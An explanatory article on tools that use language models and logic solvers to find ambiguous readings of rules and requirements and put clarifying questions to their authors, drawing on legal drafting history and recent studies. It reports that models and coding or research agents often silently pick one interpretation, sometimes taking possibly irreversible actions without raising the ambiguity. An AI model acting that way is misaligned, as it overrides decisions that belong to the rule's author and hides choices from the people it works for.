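# Language-model tools that ask the authors of rules what they meant

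## What the tools do and why they ask the author

Several software tools use a language model, a program that reads and writes text, to find out what the author of a written rule meant. Suppose a company gives its AI assistant this rule:

> The assistant must not share a user's details with another person unless the user has consented or there is an emergency and that person is a relative.

The sentence looks clear enough on a first pass, but "or" and "and" follow each other with nothing to show which parts belong together. The rule therefore has two readings, that is, two possible meanings precise enough to decide cases. One of them is

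**consent OR (emergency AND relative)**

Here consent is enough by itself, and kinship matters only in an emergency. Call this the consent-suffices reading. The other is

**(consent OR emergency) AND relative**

Now only relatives can receive the details, and only with the user's consent or in an emergency. This is the relatives-only reading. In most programming languages, AND binds more tightly than OR, which would give the consent-suffices reading. English has no such convention, and a comma after "emergency" would favor the relatives-only reading.

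The word "unless" is also ambiguous. *The Need for Clear Structure in "Plain Language" Legal Drafting* (Allen and Engholm, 1980) distinguishes a weak sense from a strong one. In the weak sense, the rule forbids sharing when the condition is false and leaves open what happens when it is true. In the strong sense, the rule also permits sharing when the condition is true. Allen and Engholm judged the strong sense the usual one in legal texts, and it is the sense to assume here, so the assistant may share if and only if the condition is true.

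Three yes-or-no facts make eight situations:

| Consent | Emergency | Relative | Consent-suffices reading | Relatives-only reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | may share | may share |
| **yes** | **yes** | **no** | **may share** | **must not** |
| yes | no | yes | may share | may share |
| **yes** | **no** | **no** | **may share** | **must not** |
| no | yes | yes | may share | may share |
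| no | yes | no | must not | must not |
| no | no | yes | must not | must not |
| no | no | no | must not | must not |

The readings disagree in the two rows with consent and no relative, whether or not there is an emergency. Either row can serve as a distinguishing case, a concrete situation that the two readings decide differently. A tool can present it to the author as an ordinary question: "Dana has agreed that the assistant may give her phone number to a colleague, who is not a relative. There is no emergency. May the assistant give him the number?" A yes selects the consent-suffices reading and a no selects the relatives-only reading, so the author does not have to think about brackets.

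Disputes over grouping reach the courts, which do not always group the same way. Allen and Engholm describe a 1965 case about an employment contract that was to run for twelve months and then renew itself "unless sooner terminated". The company dismissed an employee named Brekken within the first year, and he argued that those words qualified only the renewal. The court applied them to the whole sentence, so the company could dismiss him at any time. In a 1964 case about a Washington inheritance statute, also of the form "A and B unless C", the court applied the "unless" clause to B alone.

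### Ambiguity, vagueness and silence

People call many kinds of unclear wording "ambiguous". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) distinguishes three of them, and the sharing rule has an example of each.

*Ambiguity* means that a wording has two or more distinct readings, like the two groupings above. *Vagueness* means that a word has no sharp boundary, so some cases are borderline. A sister is a relative and a neighbour is not, but a former stepfather is a borderline case. "Emergency" is also vague, with borderline cases somewhere between a heart attack and a lost passport. *Underspecification* means that the text leaves something out. The sharing rule covers disclosure to "another person" but does not address passing the details to another program, such as a hospital's booking system. This can happen even when every word is clear. In the encyclopedia's example, someone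 who announces a visit to "one of my sisters" leaves out which sister without using any ambiguous word.

Choosing between readings can fully settle only ambiguity, because the wording already supports both readings. If a word is vague, someone first has to write more precise versions (such as "parents, children, siblings and spouses" and "anyone related by blood or marriage"), and an author who picks one is setting a boundary that the rule didn't contain. If the rule is silent about a case, the author has to add to it, since no reading of the existing words contains the missing instruction. In practice these problems can overlap. For instance, a weak "unless" would leave the sharing rule silent about every case in which its condition holds, whichever grouping the author meant.

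The distinction also affects whether drafters will welcome a question. Drafters often choose vague terms deliberately, as Allen and Engholm observe, whereas structural ambiguity usually appears to be accidental. A company may have good reasons to leave "emergency" open to judgement, but it is hard to think of a reason to leave a rule's structure ambiguous.

### Formalizations and solvers

A formalization is a reading written in a formal language, such as logic, that a program can check. It uses variables to name the relevant facts and connects them with rules, mostly of the form "if this, then that". *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a guide to a product from Amazon's cloud-computing company, AWS, gives the example of a parental-leave policy. One variable records whether an employee works full-time, another the number of months in the job, and a third whether the employee is eligible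 for leave. The rule is that if full-time is true and months is greater than 12, eligible is true. For the sharing rule, the variables are consent, emergency and relative, each either true or false, and the two formulas above are already nearly formalizations.

A solver is a program that finds a situation satisfying a set of logical conditions, or proves that none exists. To compare the two readings, the tool gives the solver both formulas and has it look for values that make the consent-suffices formula true and the relatives-only formula false. The solver returns something like "consent true, relative false, emergency false", which is Dana's case, found before anyone has described it. The tool then has the solver look for the reverse, a situation in which the relatives-only reading permits sharing and the consent-suffices reading forbids it. The solver proves that none exists, so the relatives-only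 reading is at least as strict in every situation.

A person can do this by hand with eight rows, but a rule with twenty yes-or-no conditions has more than a million combinations. A condition such as "more than 12 months" depends on a number that can take more values than any table could list. Solvers can handle these rules because they analyze the formulas and don't have to try every row.

The weak point is the earlier translation from English. AWS divides its product's work into a translation step, in which language models may make mistakes, and a validation step, in which a solver applies sound mathematics to the result. If the model puts the brackets in the wrong place, the solver will work from the wrong rule, and its sound mathematics won't correct the mistake.

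### Why the question goes to the author

Some faults in a set of rules can be found without knowing what the author wanted. Suppose the company adds: "In an emergency, the assistant must give the user's details to the ambulance crew." If the user has not consented and the crew are not relatives, both readings of the sharing rule forbid what the new rule requires. A solver can find that clash by itself, because any set of rules should be consistent. Any set should also be complete, meaning that it gives an instruction for every situation.

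No such test separates the two groupings, because both are consistent and both give a verdict in all eight situations. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, makes the general point about software that only the user can determine whether a specification is correct. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* describes a feature of an AI coding tool that divides the work in the same way, between automatic checks and questions to the user.

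A good enough model could probably often work out the answer from context, such as the company's other privacy rules. But it would be predicting what the author meant, and when both readings fit everything the author has written, greater skill at translation does not improve that prediction. *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that, in computer networks, even a model that never made an error in writing a configuration would still lack the part of the intention that the operator had left unstated.

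The author may also never have thought about Dana's colleague, and so have no intention for the model to predict. The question then prompts the author to make a decision, and the reason to ask is that the author has the authority to make it. Allen and Engholm discuss a health-insurance bill with three readings, where "billions of dollars worth of services" depended on which reading was chosen. Legislators may settle such a point themselves or leave it to agencies or courts, but Allen and Engholm think they should do so knowingly.

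Authors may not notice the gaps in their rules because, as *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) suggests, people leave out what seems obvious to them, even when it has several reasonable interpretations. A second reading is much easier to recognise once someone else has written it down. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) gave crowdworkers pairs of sentences, at least one of them ambiguous, and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. "John and Anna are married", for example, may or may not mean married to each other. Agreement between workers was slight, at 0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. When the workers then saw the possible interpretations spelled out, 93.7% of them on average accepted all the true ones, and agreement on the reworded sentences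 rose to 0.67. The workers were reading short everyday sentences rather than defending their own rules, so the result supports the idea of showing people alternatives but doesn't prove that it works on policy authors.

A tool can also try to reduce ambiguity without asking anyone. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (June 2026) announced a workflow that automatically refines variable descriptions so that ambiguous translations occur less often. This may well remove much needless confusion, but repeated translations can still all use the same grouping when the author would have rejected it.

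### What a silent choice hides

If the model doesn't ask what the author meant, it still has to choose an interpretation. In an example from Lahiri, a model asked to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 will typically write code that returns 1, 2, 3, 4. But a user who wanted every repeated number gone would expect 1, 3, 4. The code runs, and nothing in it shows that the model chose between two meanings.

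The author would be just as likely to miss such a choice in the sharing rule, because the English text stays the same. Testing might not reveal it either, since the two readings agree in six of the eight situations. A tester who tries a sister in an emergency, then a stranger without consent, gets the expected verdict both times. The choice may also vary between runs. According to *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), repeated runs on one access rule may yield different, yet valid, formal policies. Either version of the sharing rule could pass the technical checks, and which one went into service would depend on the run.

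The evidence suggests that models can't be relied on to point out ambiguities unprompted, though most of it concerns ordinary requests rather than rules. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified a majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60 to 80%. When simply given the question, they nearly always answered it, and none asked for clarification in more than about 5% of ambiguous cases. Newer models have since replaced all ten, but Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, found a similar habit in research agents, programs that search the web and write long reports, including one built on the more recent GPT-5.4. When a request lacked a key detail, the agents tended to fill the gap from their training data, often even after identifying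 the gap. Their reports met the user's needs less well but were just as well supported by the sources they cited, so this kind of error is hard to spot from the report alone.

For code-writing agents, *ClarEval* (2026) calls the pattern a "silent failure" and reports that it is the most common error when the agent gets a single instruction and no conversation. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents given verbs such as "clear", which could mean archive, delete, publish or resolve. Across five cases, no agent raised the ambiguity before acting, even when the action might be irreversible. Five cases are few, but they show why an organisation would want a fixed procedure to trigger the question instead of leaving it to the model.

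### Who the authors are, and the five steps

The people who answer these questions have different jobs. Compliance staff own the HR handbooks and compliance manuals that companies feed into products like the AWS one. Product teams write software requirements. Network operators write rules about which traffic may pass, and the order of these rules matters because the first one that matches decides. In one campus network with 11,088 access lists, Mondal and colleagues found conflicting overlaps between rules in 37.7% of the lists. Putting a new rule above or below an old one at any of these overlaps could change what the network does. Writers of rules for AI behaviour are a newer group. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) translates the instructions of AI agents into a formal policy language called Cedar, and uses a second language model to judge whether the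 result keeps to the spirit of the original. Such a judge could accept either version of the sharing rule as faithful.

Whoever the author is, the work falls into five steps, though not every tool carries out all of them:

1. **Generate readings.** A language model turns the rule into several formalizations. For the sharing rule, this should yield both groupings.
2. **Find differences.** A solver compares the formalizations and returns the situations that they decide differently, here the two with consent and no relative.
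3. **Pose questions.** The tool turns a difference into plain language. It can describe the readings themselves ("Must the recipient always be a relative, or only in an emergency?") or present a case such as Dana's.
4. **Choose the next question.** Two readings need only one good question. With a dozen readings, some questions rule out far more than others, and the author's patience is limited.
5. **Revise the rule.** The answers go back into the text, so that the next reader does not face the same doubt. If the author says yes to Dana's colleague, the rule might become: "The assistant may share a user's details with another person only if (a) the user has consented, or (b) there is an emergency and that person is a relative."

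*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of language models in network operations, similarly recommends asking a small set of questions and recording the answers before generating changes to the network.

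## Producing the alternative readings

A common way to find alternative readings is to have a language model translate the same rule into logic several times. The model's word choice is partly random, so ten translations of one sentence will rarely be identical. If the sentence has two plausible meanings, some translations may follow one and some the other, and a solver can separate them.

### Sampling and grouping

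The tool starts with a vocabulary, a list of variables that every translation must use. Without it, one translation might contain "consent" and another "user_agreed", and a solver would treat these as unrelated facts. The tool then sends the model, say, ten separate requests, each containing the rule and the vocabulary, so that no translation influences the next.

Many of the ten formulas will differ in form but not in meaning. For the sharing rule, one translation might be

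**consent OR (emergency AND relative)**

and another

**(consent OR emergency) AND (consent OR relative)**

The longer formula looks rather like the relatives-only reading, but it permits sharing in the same five situations as the consent-suffices reading.

The solver compares two formulas as it compared the two groupings of the sharing rule, by searching in both directions for a situation that one permits and the other forbids. If there is none, the formulas are logically equivalent and go into the same group; otherwise they go into different groups. A formula equivalent to one member of a group is equivalent to all of them, so the solver needs to compare each new formula with only one member of each group.

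The groups that remain separate are the candidate readings. They are only candidates, because a mistake can also put a translation in its own group.

### Semantic entropy

A tool needs some way to decide whether a split is worth the author's time. Semantic entropy measures how widely the translations spread over the groups. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the samples in each group, the entropy in bits is

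**H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)**

For ten samples that split 6–4, this gives 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322, or about 0.97 bits. Other splits work the same way:

| Split of ten samples | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
| 10–0 | 0 |
| 9–1 | 0.47 |
| 6–4 | 0.97 |
| 6–3–1 | 1.30 |
| 4–3–2–1 | 1.85 |
| ten groups of one | 3.32 |

Entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups. A 6–4 split over whether strangers may receive a user's details scores the same as a 6–4 split over what happens at exactly midnight. Entropy also can't show which group is right, since ten identical readings score zero even if they are all wrong.

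### Kiro's three outcomes

Kiro's requirements analysis uses this measure to decide when to ask. AWS released the feature on May 12, 2026, as SiliconANGLE reported in *AWS Kiro accelerates software development by proving code correctness* (2026).

The analysis begins with refinement, in which a language model rewrites vague requirements as testable ones. Kiro's example is a requirement for deleting a property from a rental platform. One of the draft's five criteria required the platform to "remove" the record, while another required it to keep the record for audits. The model kept two criteria unchanged, rewrote three and added three for situations the draft had missed, such as a property with active leases.

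The next stage is formalization. The model writes a vocabulary, turns each criterion into an if-then formula, and adds background assertions, facts that the requirements take for granted, such as that a duration is never negative. The tool samples several formalizations of each criterion, groups them with a solver and computes the entropy. Two thresholds then separate three outcomes:

- **Below the low threshold**, the tool accepts the translation and uses a formula from the largest group.
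- **Between the thresholds**, it compares the two largest groups, finds the situations where they differ, and turns the difference into a two-option question for the author.
- **Above the high threshold**, it discards the translation as unreliable, and the criterion needs rewording.

Kiro describes both thresholds as configurable but doesn't give their values or the number of samples. Suppose, for illustration, that they were 0.5 and 1.5 bits. A 9–1 split would then not lead to a question, so the author would never see the reading with one sample, even if it was the intended one. A 6–4 split and a 6–3–1 split would each lead to a question, but the question for the 6–3–1 split would leave out the reading with one sample.

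The upper threshold can also exclude rules that the author could clarify by answering two simple questions, because the entropies of independent ambiguities add up. If the model split 6–4 on the grouping in the sharing rule and, independently, 6–4 on the weak and strong senses of "unless", the expected entropy would be about 1.94 bits. With these invented thresholds, the tool would discard the translation as unreliable.

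### VERIMED and medical devices

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, use a simpler test, in which their system, VERIMED, treats any split between formalizations as a sign of ambiguity. They tried it on 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which filters the blood of patients whose kidneys have failed. The design called for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate each requirement five times, at a setting that makes its output more varied. Every translation used the same 85 variables.

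VERIMED flagged 12 of the 64 requirements (18.8%). Several of the disagreements between formalizations concerned the ends of numerical ranges. One requirement set an air-volume limit of 0.2 mL for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min", and the next set a limit of 0.3 mL for "200 to 400 mL/min". The formalizations disagreed at exactly 200 mL/min, where the text supports either limit. This ambiguity is easy to overlook when reading the requirements one at a time.

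VERIMED gives the model the situations in which the formalizations disagree and has it rewrite the requirement until new translations agree. The user sees the result only then, without having been asked to choose between the readings. All 12 requirements reached agreement, which shows only that the model now translates them consistently. One requirement originally had a pump deliver anti-coagulant "at the set rate or set volume". The rewritten version says "at exactly the set rate" and drops the volume option, a change that a hurried reviewer could easily miss.

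Some of the published figures don't fit the stated design. Hall and Eiers list 14 distinct encodings for one requirement and six for each of two others, but five translations can produce at most five. They also report that only 44.0% of pairs of translations agreed, but the 52 requirements without disagreement would alone put the figure above 80%. The 12 flags may therefore come from more than five samples per requirement. Hall and Eiers did not compare the flags with human judgments of ambiguity, so the 18.8% measures the share of requirements for which the model's translations differed.

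### Why the largest group is a poor guess

A tool that adopts the most common reading instead of asking the author can get the rule wrong. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, had Claude Opus 4.6 formalize each of 64 safety rules for AWS cloud services ten times. All ten formalizations were equivalent for 44 of the rules. For the other 20, an expert established the right reading, which the researchers checked by deploying configurations that obeyed or broke each rule. The largest group of equivalent formalizations matched the expert's reading for only 8 of those 20 rules. For 7 it was stricter than necessary, and for 5 it permitted something that the rule should forbid.

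One of the rules required logging for all "methods", the operations that a web service offers. Its ten formalizations fell into groups of four, three, two and one. The largest group required every method to have logging, which a service with no methods satisfies automatically. The group of three also required at least one method to exist, and this was the correct reading. The rule's author could have settled this by saying whether a service without methods complies. A tool that compared the two largest groups would have found that question, but the split had an entropy of 1.85 bits, so a strict upper threshold would have stopped the tool from asking.

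Acar and Goldweber propose a different way to choose. Their program arranges the groups from strict to loose, and at each step a language model judges whether the extra situations that the looser formula permits still satisfy the rule. This method selected a safe formula for all 20 rules and the expert's reading for 18. That is a strong result for security rules, where erring on the strict side is usually acceptable. The method would suit the sharing rule less well. If the author meant that consent is enough, choosing the stricter, relatives-only reading would wrongly stop the assistant from giving Dana's number to her colleague. The same model also writes the formulas and judges them, and Acar and Goldweber acknowledge that it can misread the rule in the same way both times.

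### When every sample makes the same choice

A unanimous result can mean that the rule is clear or that the model strongly tends to produce one reading even when others are possible. Acar and Goldweber report accuracy only for the 20 rules with split results, which leaves open how many of the 44 unanimous results were correct.

Sampling several translations can easily miss a less common reading. If the model produces a reading in a share p of its translations, the chance that n translations all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a reading that appears 20% of the time, that chance is 33% with five samples and 11% with ten. For one that appears 5% of the time, the chances are 77% and 60%. Taking more samples lowers the chance of a miss, unless the model never produces the reading at all.

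The best recent evidence on how well models produce alternative readings comes from database queries. For *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) wrote 204 requests that each leave one calculation open. For example, "the average rental price per day" could mean the average of each film's daily price, or the average price divided by the average rental period. If one film rents at $6 for two days and another at $6 for six days, the two readings give $2.00 and $1.50. The researchers drew five samples from each of four models on 55 of the requests, and no model produced both readings for more than 14 of them. When the prompt told Claude Sonnet 5.5 to state its assumptions and give alternatives, it gave both readings in a single response for 34 of the 55.

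The models were able to produce most of the readings they had missed. When Xu and colleagues explicitly asked for a missed reading, the same model computed it correctly in 72–94% of cases. Policy rules may differ from database queries in this respect, but there is no obvious reason why models would be less prone to miss readings in less precise text.

### Asking the model for alternatives

These results suggest asking the model openly for different readings. Early models were poor at this. In the 2023 study by Liu and colleagues, human judges accepted only 32% of GPT-4's attempts to spell out the meanings of ambiguous sentences, compared with 90% of the human-written versions. Current models do better but still leave many readings out. The four models that Xu and colleagues tested returned both readings of a request in only 15% (GPT-6 Luna) to 58% (Sonnet 5.5) of the cases where they could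 compute both. On AMBROSIA, a set of questions with ambiguous or vague wording, the models returned every reading for 12–28% of the questions whose readings they could all compute.

Xu and colleagues then compared several ways of getting more readings out of two of the models. The table shows how many requests received all their readings:

| Method | AMBROSIA, Sonnet 5.5 (of 90) | AMBROSIA, GPT-6 Sol (of 90) | Open calculations, Sonnet 5.5 (of 111) | Open calculations, GPT-6 Sol (of 111) |
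|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 26 | 18 | 64 | 47 |
| Three responses, pooled | 31 | 24 | 72 | 60 |
| List readings for every request, then answer each | 30 | 54 | 10 | 35 |
| Decide first whether the request is open, then answer each reading | 32 | 37 | 78 | 62 |
| The same, with an extra search for missing readings | 37 | 45 | 79 | 68 |

Listing readings for every request gave the highest AMBROSIA score, 54 of 90, but only 43.7% of the queries this method returned for clear questions, using the same model, were right. Deciding first whether a request is ambiguous avoids many of these errors, and may be more useful for a tool whose questions take up an author's time. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, pursue a similar balance by training models to list several readings only when a request is ambiguous. Still, no method found every reading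 for much more than half of the AMBROSIA questions.

Requiring variety from a model also creates false alarms. In a second study, Acar and Goldweber had the model write ten *distinct* formalizations in one response, and 86.4% of the statements split, compared with 31.2% in the first study. The prompt may not account for the whole increase, because the second study used different statements, many of them deliberately altered versions of the original 64, and gave the model no background information about them. But a model that must produce ten different answers will do so even when a rule is unambiguous, and the rule's author would have to answer questions about readings that nobody would seriously hold.

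Even this pressure did not guarantee that the right reading appeared. For at least 10 of the 152 statements that split, none of the formulas was strict enough to enforce the rule, so the intended reading, which is strict enough by definition, must have been missing. A question offering any two of those formulas would have had no correct answer.

A tool can get more useful variety by specifying what should vary. For the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated", Acar and Goldweber described two settings to the model, a trusted internal network and an open network that handles card payments. For each setting, they had the model write the strictest reading and then progressively looser ones. This gave six distinct readings, including a combination of safeguards missing from the researchers' hand-written list.

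Other approaches avoid sampling. *FOL-Proof* (2026) uses fixed linguistic rules to derive the possible readings of a sentence, then checks whether a model's formula is equivalent to one of them. These rules don't have the model's tendencies and could well recover both groupings of the sharing rule. However, if the method were used only to check a single translation, it would accept either grouping, since both are legitimate readings. A tool would have to show the author the derived readings. For the network rules that Mondal and colleagues study, the alternatives are simpler still, because they are the possible positions of a new rule in an existing list.

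### Differences in impossible situations

Two formulas can also end up in different groups because the solver hasn't been given facts that every human reader knows. Suppose one translation of a software requirement uses the condition "if a timeout has occurred" and another uses "if the duration exceeds the maximum". The solver treats these as separate variables, so it can report a situation in which a timeout has occurred although no time has passed. An author asked about that situation will reasonably conclude that the tool is broken.

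Background assertions prevent this by ruling out impossible situations before the comparison. VERIMED, for example, includes the constraint that flow rates can't be negative. Kiro samples candidate assertions from the model several times and keeps those that recur often enough, but its developers still regard unstated domain knowledge as the area where the analysis could improve most.

A wrong assertion does more damage than a missing one because it can hide a real ambiguity. Suppose the model added to the sharing rule the assumption that users only consent to sharing with relatives. This would rule out both situations in which the two groupings disagree, so the solver would correctly report that they are equivalent under this assumption, and the author would never see Dana's case. Keeping the assertions that recur most often doesn't prevent this if the model makes the same false assumption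 every time.

### Vague words that become variables

The analysis can miss vague words even when every translation is faithful. If all ten translations of the sharing rule use the variable "emergency" in the same way, the solver will find no disagreement about it, but two employees may still disagree about whether a lost passport counts as an emergency. The formula doesn't settle this, so whoever sets the variable has to decide.

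One requirement that VERIMED flagged says that the machine will bypass the dialyzer if the concentration of the dialysis fluid is "incorrect". The first translations of it fell into two groups. The rewritten requirement states what a bypass involves but still does not define "incorrect". The new translations all agreed, so VERIMED counted the requirement as having one reading, although an engineer couldn't tell from it which concentrations should trigger the bypass.

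Kiro's refinement stage is meant to catch such words before formalization. According to Kiro, an untreated phrase such as "implement soft deletion" turns into a single opaque variable that a solver can establish very little about. Kiro's documentation page *Analyze Requirements* lists "large files" and "fast response times" among the wordings the feature should catch.

But when a model makes a word precise, it also sets what the word covers, and refinement can settle other questions too. In the property example, the model replaced "remove the record" with an instruction to hide the record from users, and added a rule against deleting properties with active leases. Elsewhere, the same Kiro description gives "remove the record" as an example of an ambiguity to put to the author. So the author may not get that question if the refinement stage has already answered it.

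## Asking the author to choose between stated readings

Once a tool has two readings of a rule, it can state both and let the author pick one. For the sharing rule, it could ask whether consent alone is enough or whether the recipient must always be a relative. Lawyers worked on questions like this long before language models existed.

### Forcing a choice in legal drafting

In *Symbolic Logic*, the legal scholar Layman Allen (1957) traced much litigation to ambiguities that drafters had never noticed. He proposed that drafters break each sentence into parts, arrange the parts as "if … then", and join them with a few defined symbols. A word such as "or" corresponds to several of these symbols, so the drafter has to decide what it means.

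One of his examples is an English will that left money to "charitable or benevolent" objects of the executors' choice. The law let executors choose between charities, but not between charities and other causes. In *Chichester Diocesan Fund v. Simpson* (1944), the House of Lords held that "or" allowed gifts to benevolent causes that were not charities, so the bequest failed. With Allen's method, the drafter would have had five choices:

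| Choice for "or" | Objects the executors could pick | Would the bequest have stood? |
|---|---|---|
| and | those both charitable and benevolent | yes |
| that is to say | charitable ones, also described as benevolent | yes |
| either or both | charitable, benevolent or both | no |
| either but not both | charitable or benevolent, but not both | no |
| "or", left ambiguous on purpose | whatever a court decides | no, as it turned out |

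Allen had little doubt that the drafter would have picked one of the two valid choices. That seems optimistic, because "either or both" is a natural way to describe a wish to support good causes, and a drafter who had forgotten the rule about charities could easily have chosen it. One of the judges, whom Allen quotes in a footnote, thought the testator would have had the word "benevolent" cut out if someone had warned him that this wording would send his money to his first cousins once removed. A question that included this warning would be more useful than a choice among the five symbols, because none of them shows what will happen to the money.

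The number of readings can also grow quickly. Under section 65 of the Uniform Sales Act, a model law for American states, a seller could cancel a sale if the goods were undelivered, the buyer had defaulted in one of three ways, and the seller gave notice. Allen pointed out that the text is unclear about whether each condition is essential or the seller might also be able to cancel without it. Two possibilities for each of the three conditions give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 readings. A drafter would struggle to compare all eight at once, but could answer a separate question about each condition.

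### The query method and its reversal

Allen's later "query method" was a teaching exercise in which the student asked the questions, not a way of questioning drafters. In *Normalized Legal Drafting and the Query Method*, Allen and Engholm (1978) describe giving the student the separate statements that make up a statute, to be reconnected with "and", "or", "not", "if" and "then". The student asks questions about the correct structure and gets answers from a computer, a printed pamphlet or another student.

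In their example, a statute about uncooperative witnesses, the student asks whether a witness who ignores a subpoena may be fined, and the answer is no. When the student adds that the court has held the witness in contempt, the answer is yes, so the fine depends on the contempt finding. The student reconstructs the whole statute in 14 questions. This works only because someone has already settled what the statute says and stored the answer. With an ambiguous new rule, the author is the one who can supply the answer, so the computer has to ask.

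Allen and Saxon (1988), in *Exploring Computer-Aided Generation of Questions for Normalizing Legal Rules*, developed questions of that kind for drafters and legal experts. Their simplest example has seven words: "Applicants shall register unless they are minors." The question about "unless" offers four readings, all of which require adults to register:

- **A.** The rule says nothing about minors.
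- **B.** Minors need not register.
- **C.** Minors must not register.
- **D.** Something else follows for minors, which the drafter has to specify.

A separate question offers three meanings of "shall". In the first, applicants have a duty to register, but whether they have the legal power to do so is left unspecified. In the second, they have the power and a duty to use it, as with compulsory voting. In the third, they have the power and are free to decide whether to use it, as with voluntary voting. Together, the two questions distinguish 12 readings (4 × 3). A drafter who wants to leave the meaning open can keep the ordinary word "shall".

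A program called GENERATE helped produce these questions from a stored list of meanings, including ten for "unless". For one "unless" in the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on commercial transactions, Allen and Saxon still had to cut the ten meanings to three by hand. They warned that users must keep checking whether the right meaning is missing from the list.

Writing a question about a rule can involve choosing what part of the rule means. The same section of the code contains the phrase "in such case", which could refer to more than one earlier statement. Allen and Saxon picked one, partly because it simplified their analysis, and then asked about another ambiguity in the phrase. They disclosed this in a note, but an expert who saw only the question would not have known that they had already settled part of the interpretation.

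Some evidence suggests that the resulting style, called normalized drafting, helps readers. Allen and Engholm report that law students answered questions on normalized tax provisions about 20% faster and 30% more accurately than questions on the originals. Tennessee enacted some statutes in this form, as Gray describes in *How Expert Systems in Legislative Drafting Might Influence the Law*. But the students were reading finished text, so their results don't show whether drafters pick the reading they intended. In *The Status of Normalized Drafting* (1989), Ziegler was still calling for the approach to be tested empirically.

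### Kiro's two-option questions

A stored list works for "unless" and "or", which have a limited number of meanings wherever they appear, but nobody could list the possible meanings of every phrase in a software requirement. Kiro gets possible meanings from a language model and asks about a phrase when the model's translations disagree moderately.

In the format that Kiro describes, every finding becomes a plain-language question with two answers. Answer A keeps the requirement as it is, and answer B changes it in a specific way. For the rental platform's requirement to "remove the record" of a property, the question explains that the phrase could mean destroying the record or marking it as deleted and retaining it for audits. The author then has two choices:

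- **A. Keep as-is:** the record is gone.
- **B. Change:** the platform retains the record but hides it from users.

Answer A keeps the wording and also gives it one of its two meanings. According to Kiro, a language model then rewrites the affected requirements to make the author's choices explicit, but it's unclear how this applies to a requirement the author has chosen to keep. If the words stay the same, the next developer can still read "remove" the other way. Authors who haven't thought much about the question may also choose A because it is labeled "keep as-is".

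The same format serves five types of question:

| Type | What the analysis found | Kiro's example | What the author decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | A sentence has two plausible meanings | "Remove the record" | Which meaning is right |
| Conflict | Two rules demand incompatible results | Out-of-stock orders go on backorder, but no order may go on backorder | Which rule wins, or how to narrow one |
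| Completeness | No rule covers a possible situation | An order that is neither newly submitted nor cancelled | Whether the silence is intentional |
| Accepted scenario | The rules permit a surprising behaviour | Using stored data when fresh data is available | Whether to go on permitting it |
| Rejected scenario | The rules forbid a surprising behaviour | Rejecting a search that contains only spaces before trimming it | Whether to go on forbidding it |

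Only the ambiguity questions are about what a sentence means. The others are about the consequences of a translation that the tool has already accepted. A solver can produce far more accepted and rejected scenarios than anyone would want to read, so a language model selects those that look surprising given the purpose of the feature.

A choice between two answers suits some of these types better than others. If no rule covers a situation, the author can reasonably leave the gap or fill it. In the backorder conflict, keeping both rules leaves requirements that no program can satisfy. The author could also repair the conflict in several ways, such as dropping the ban, dropping the backorder rule or limiting the ban to certain products, but answer B can propose only one.

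The current product is more flexible than this description suggests. According to Kiro's documentation, the author can choose a suggested fix, type a different answer, or dismiss the question if the ambiguity is intentional. Dismissing it has much the same effect as Allen's option of leaving "or" ambiguous on purpose. Kiro also lets the author have a language model pick the answers. This saves time but defeats the purpose of asking, since a model then chooses between readings that a model produced.

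### Ambiguity findings in Amazon Bedrock

Automated Reasoning checks, the AWS product with the parental-leave policy, are part of Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI applications. They also present competing readings, usually of a chatbot's question and answer rather than of the policy itself. The product checks whether a chatbot's answers agree with a company's policy by translating each question and answer into values for the policy's variables. If the translations disagree too much, the product returns an ambiguity finding instead of a verdict. According to AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy*, the finding contains up to two competing interpretations and up to two scenarios that illustrate the difference.

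The text with two interpretations is therefore a conversation, or a test the policy author wrote to imitate one. But the usual fix is to edit the policy's variable descriptions, the notes that define what each variable covers for the translation models.

Suppose a full-time employee mentions "2 years of service". In AWS's example, the policy has two variables that could record this:

- **tenureMonths:** "How long the employee has worked in months."
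- **monthsOfService:** "The employee's months of service."

One translation sets tenureMonths to 24 and the other sets monthsOfService to 24. If the leave rule requires tenureMonths to be greater than 12, the employee qualifies under the first translation. The second leaves tenureMonths without a value, so the solver can't determine whether the employee qualifies.

Asking the author which variable the employee meant would be pointless, because the policy needs only one. AWS recommends deleting monthsOfService, updating any rules that use it, and expanding the description of tenureMonths to include synonyms such as "seniority". The new description also includes the fact that 2 years equals 24 months, which helps prevent the translation from recording "2 years" as the number 2.

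The new description can change the policy because it counts the months for which the company has "continuously employed" the person, and neither of the old descriptions mentioned continuity. Someone who worked for ten months, left, and came back for another ten has worked for 20 months in total but only ten continuously, and so no longer meets the condition. AWS's improved description of full-time work also sets a threshold of 40 hours a week, so an employee who mentions a 37.5-hour week would count as part-time, even if the company treats that as a full-time job.

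Other ambiguities come from the question rather than the descriptions. "Can they take leave?" doesn't identify the employee, and only the person asking can say who "they" are, so AWS recommends that the application ask that person. A customer can also lower the required level of agreement between translations, which AWS calls a last resort. This produces fewer ambiguity findings but lets more wrong translations through.

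### What the author still approves

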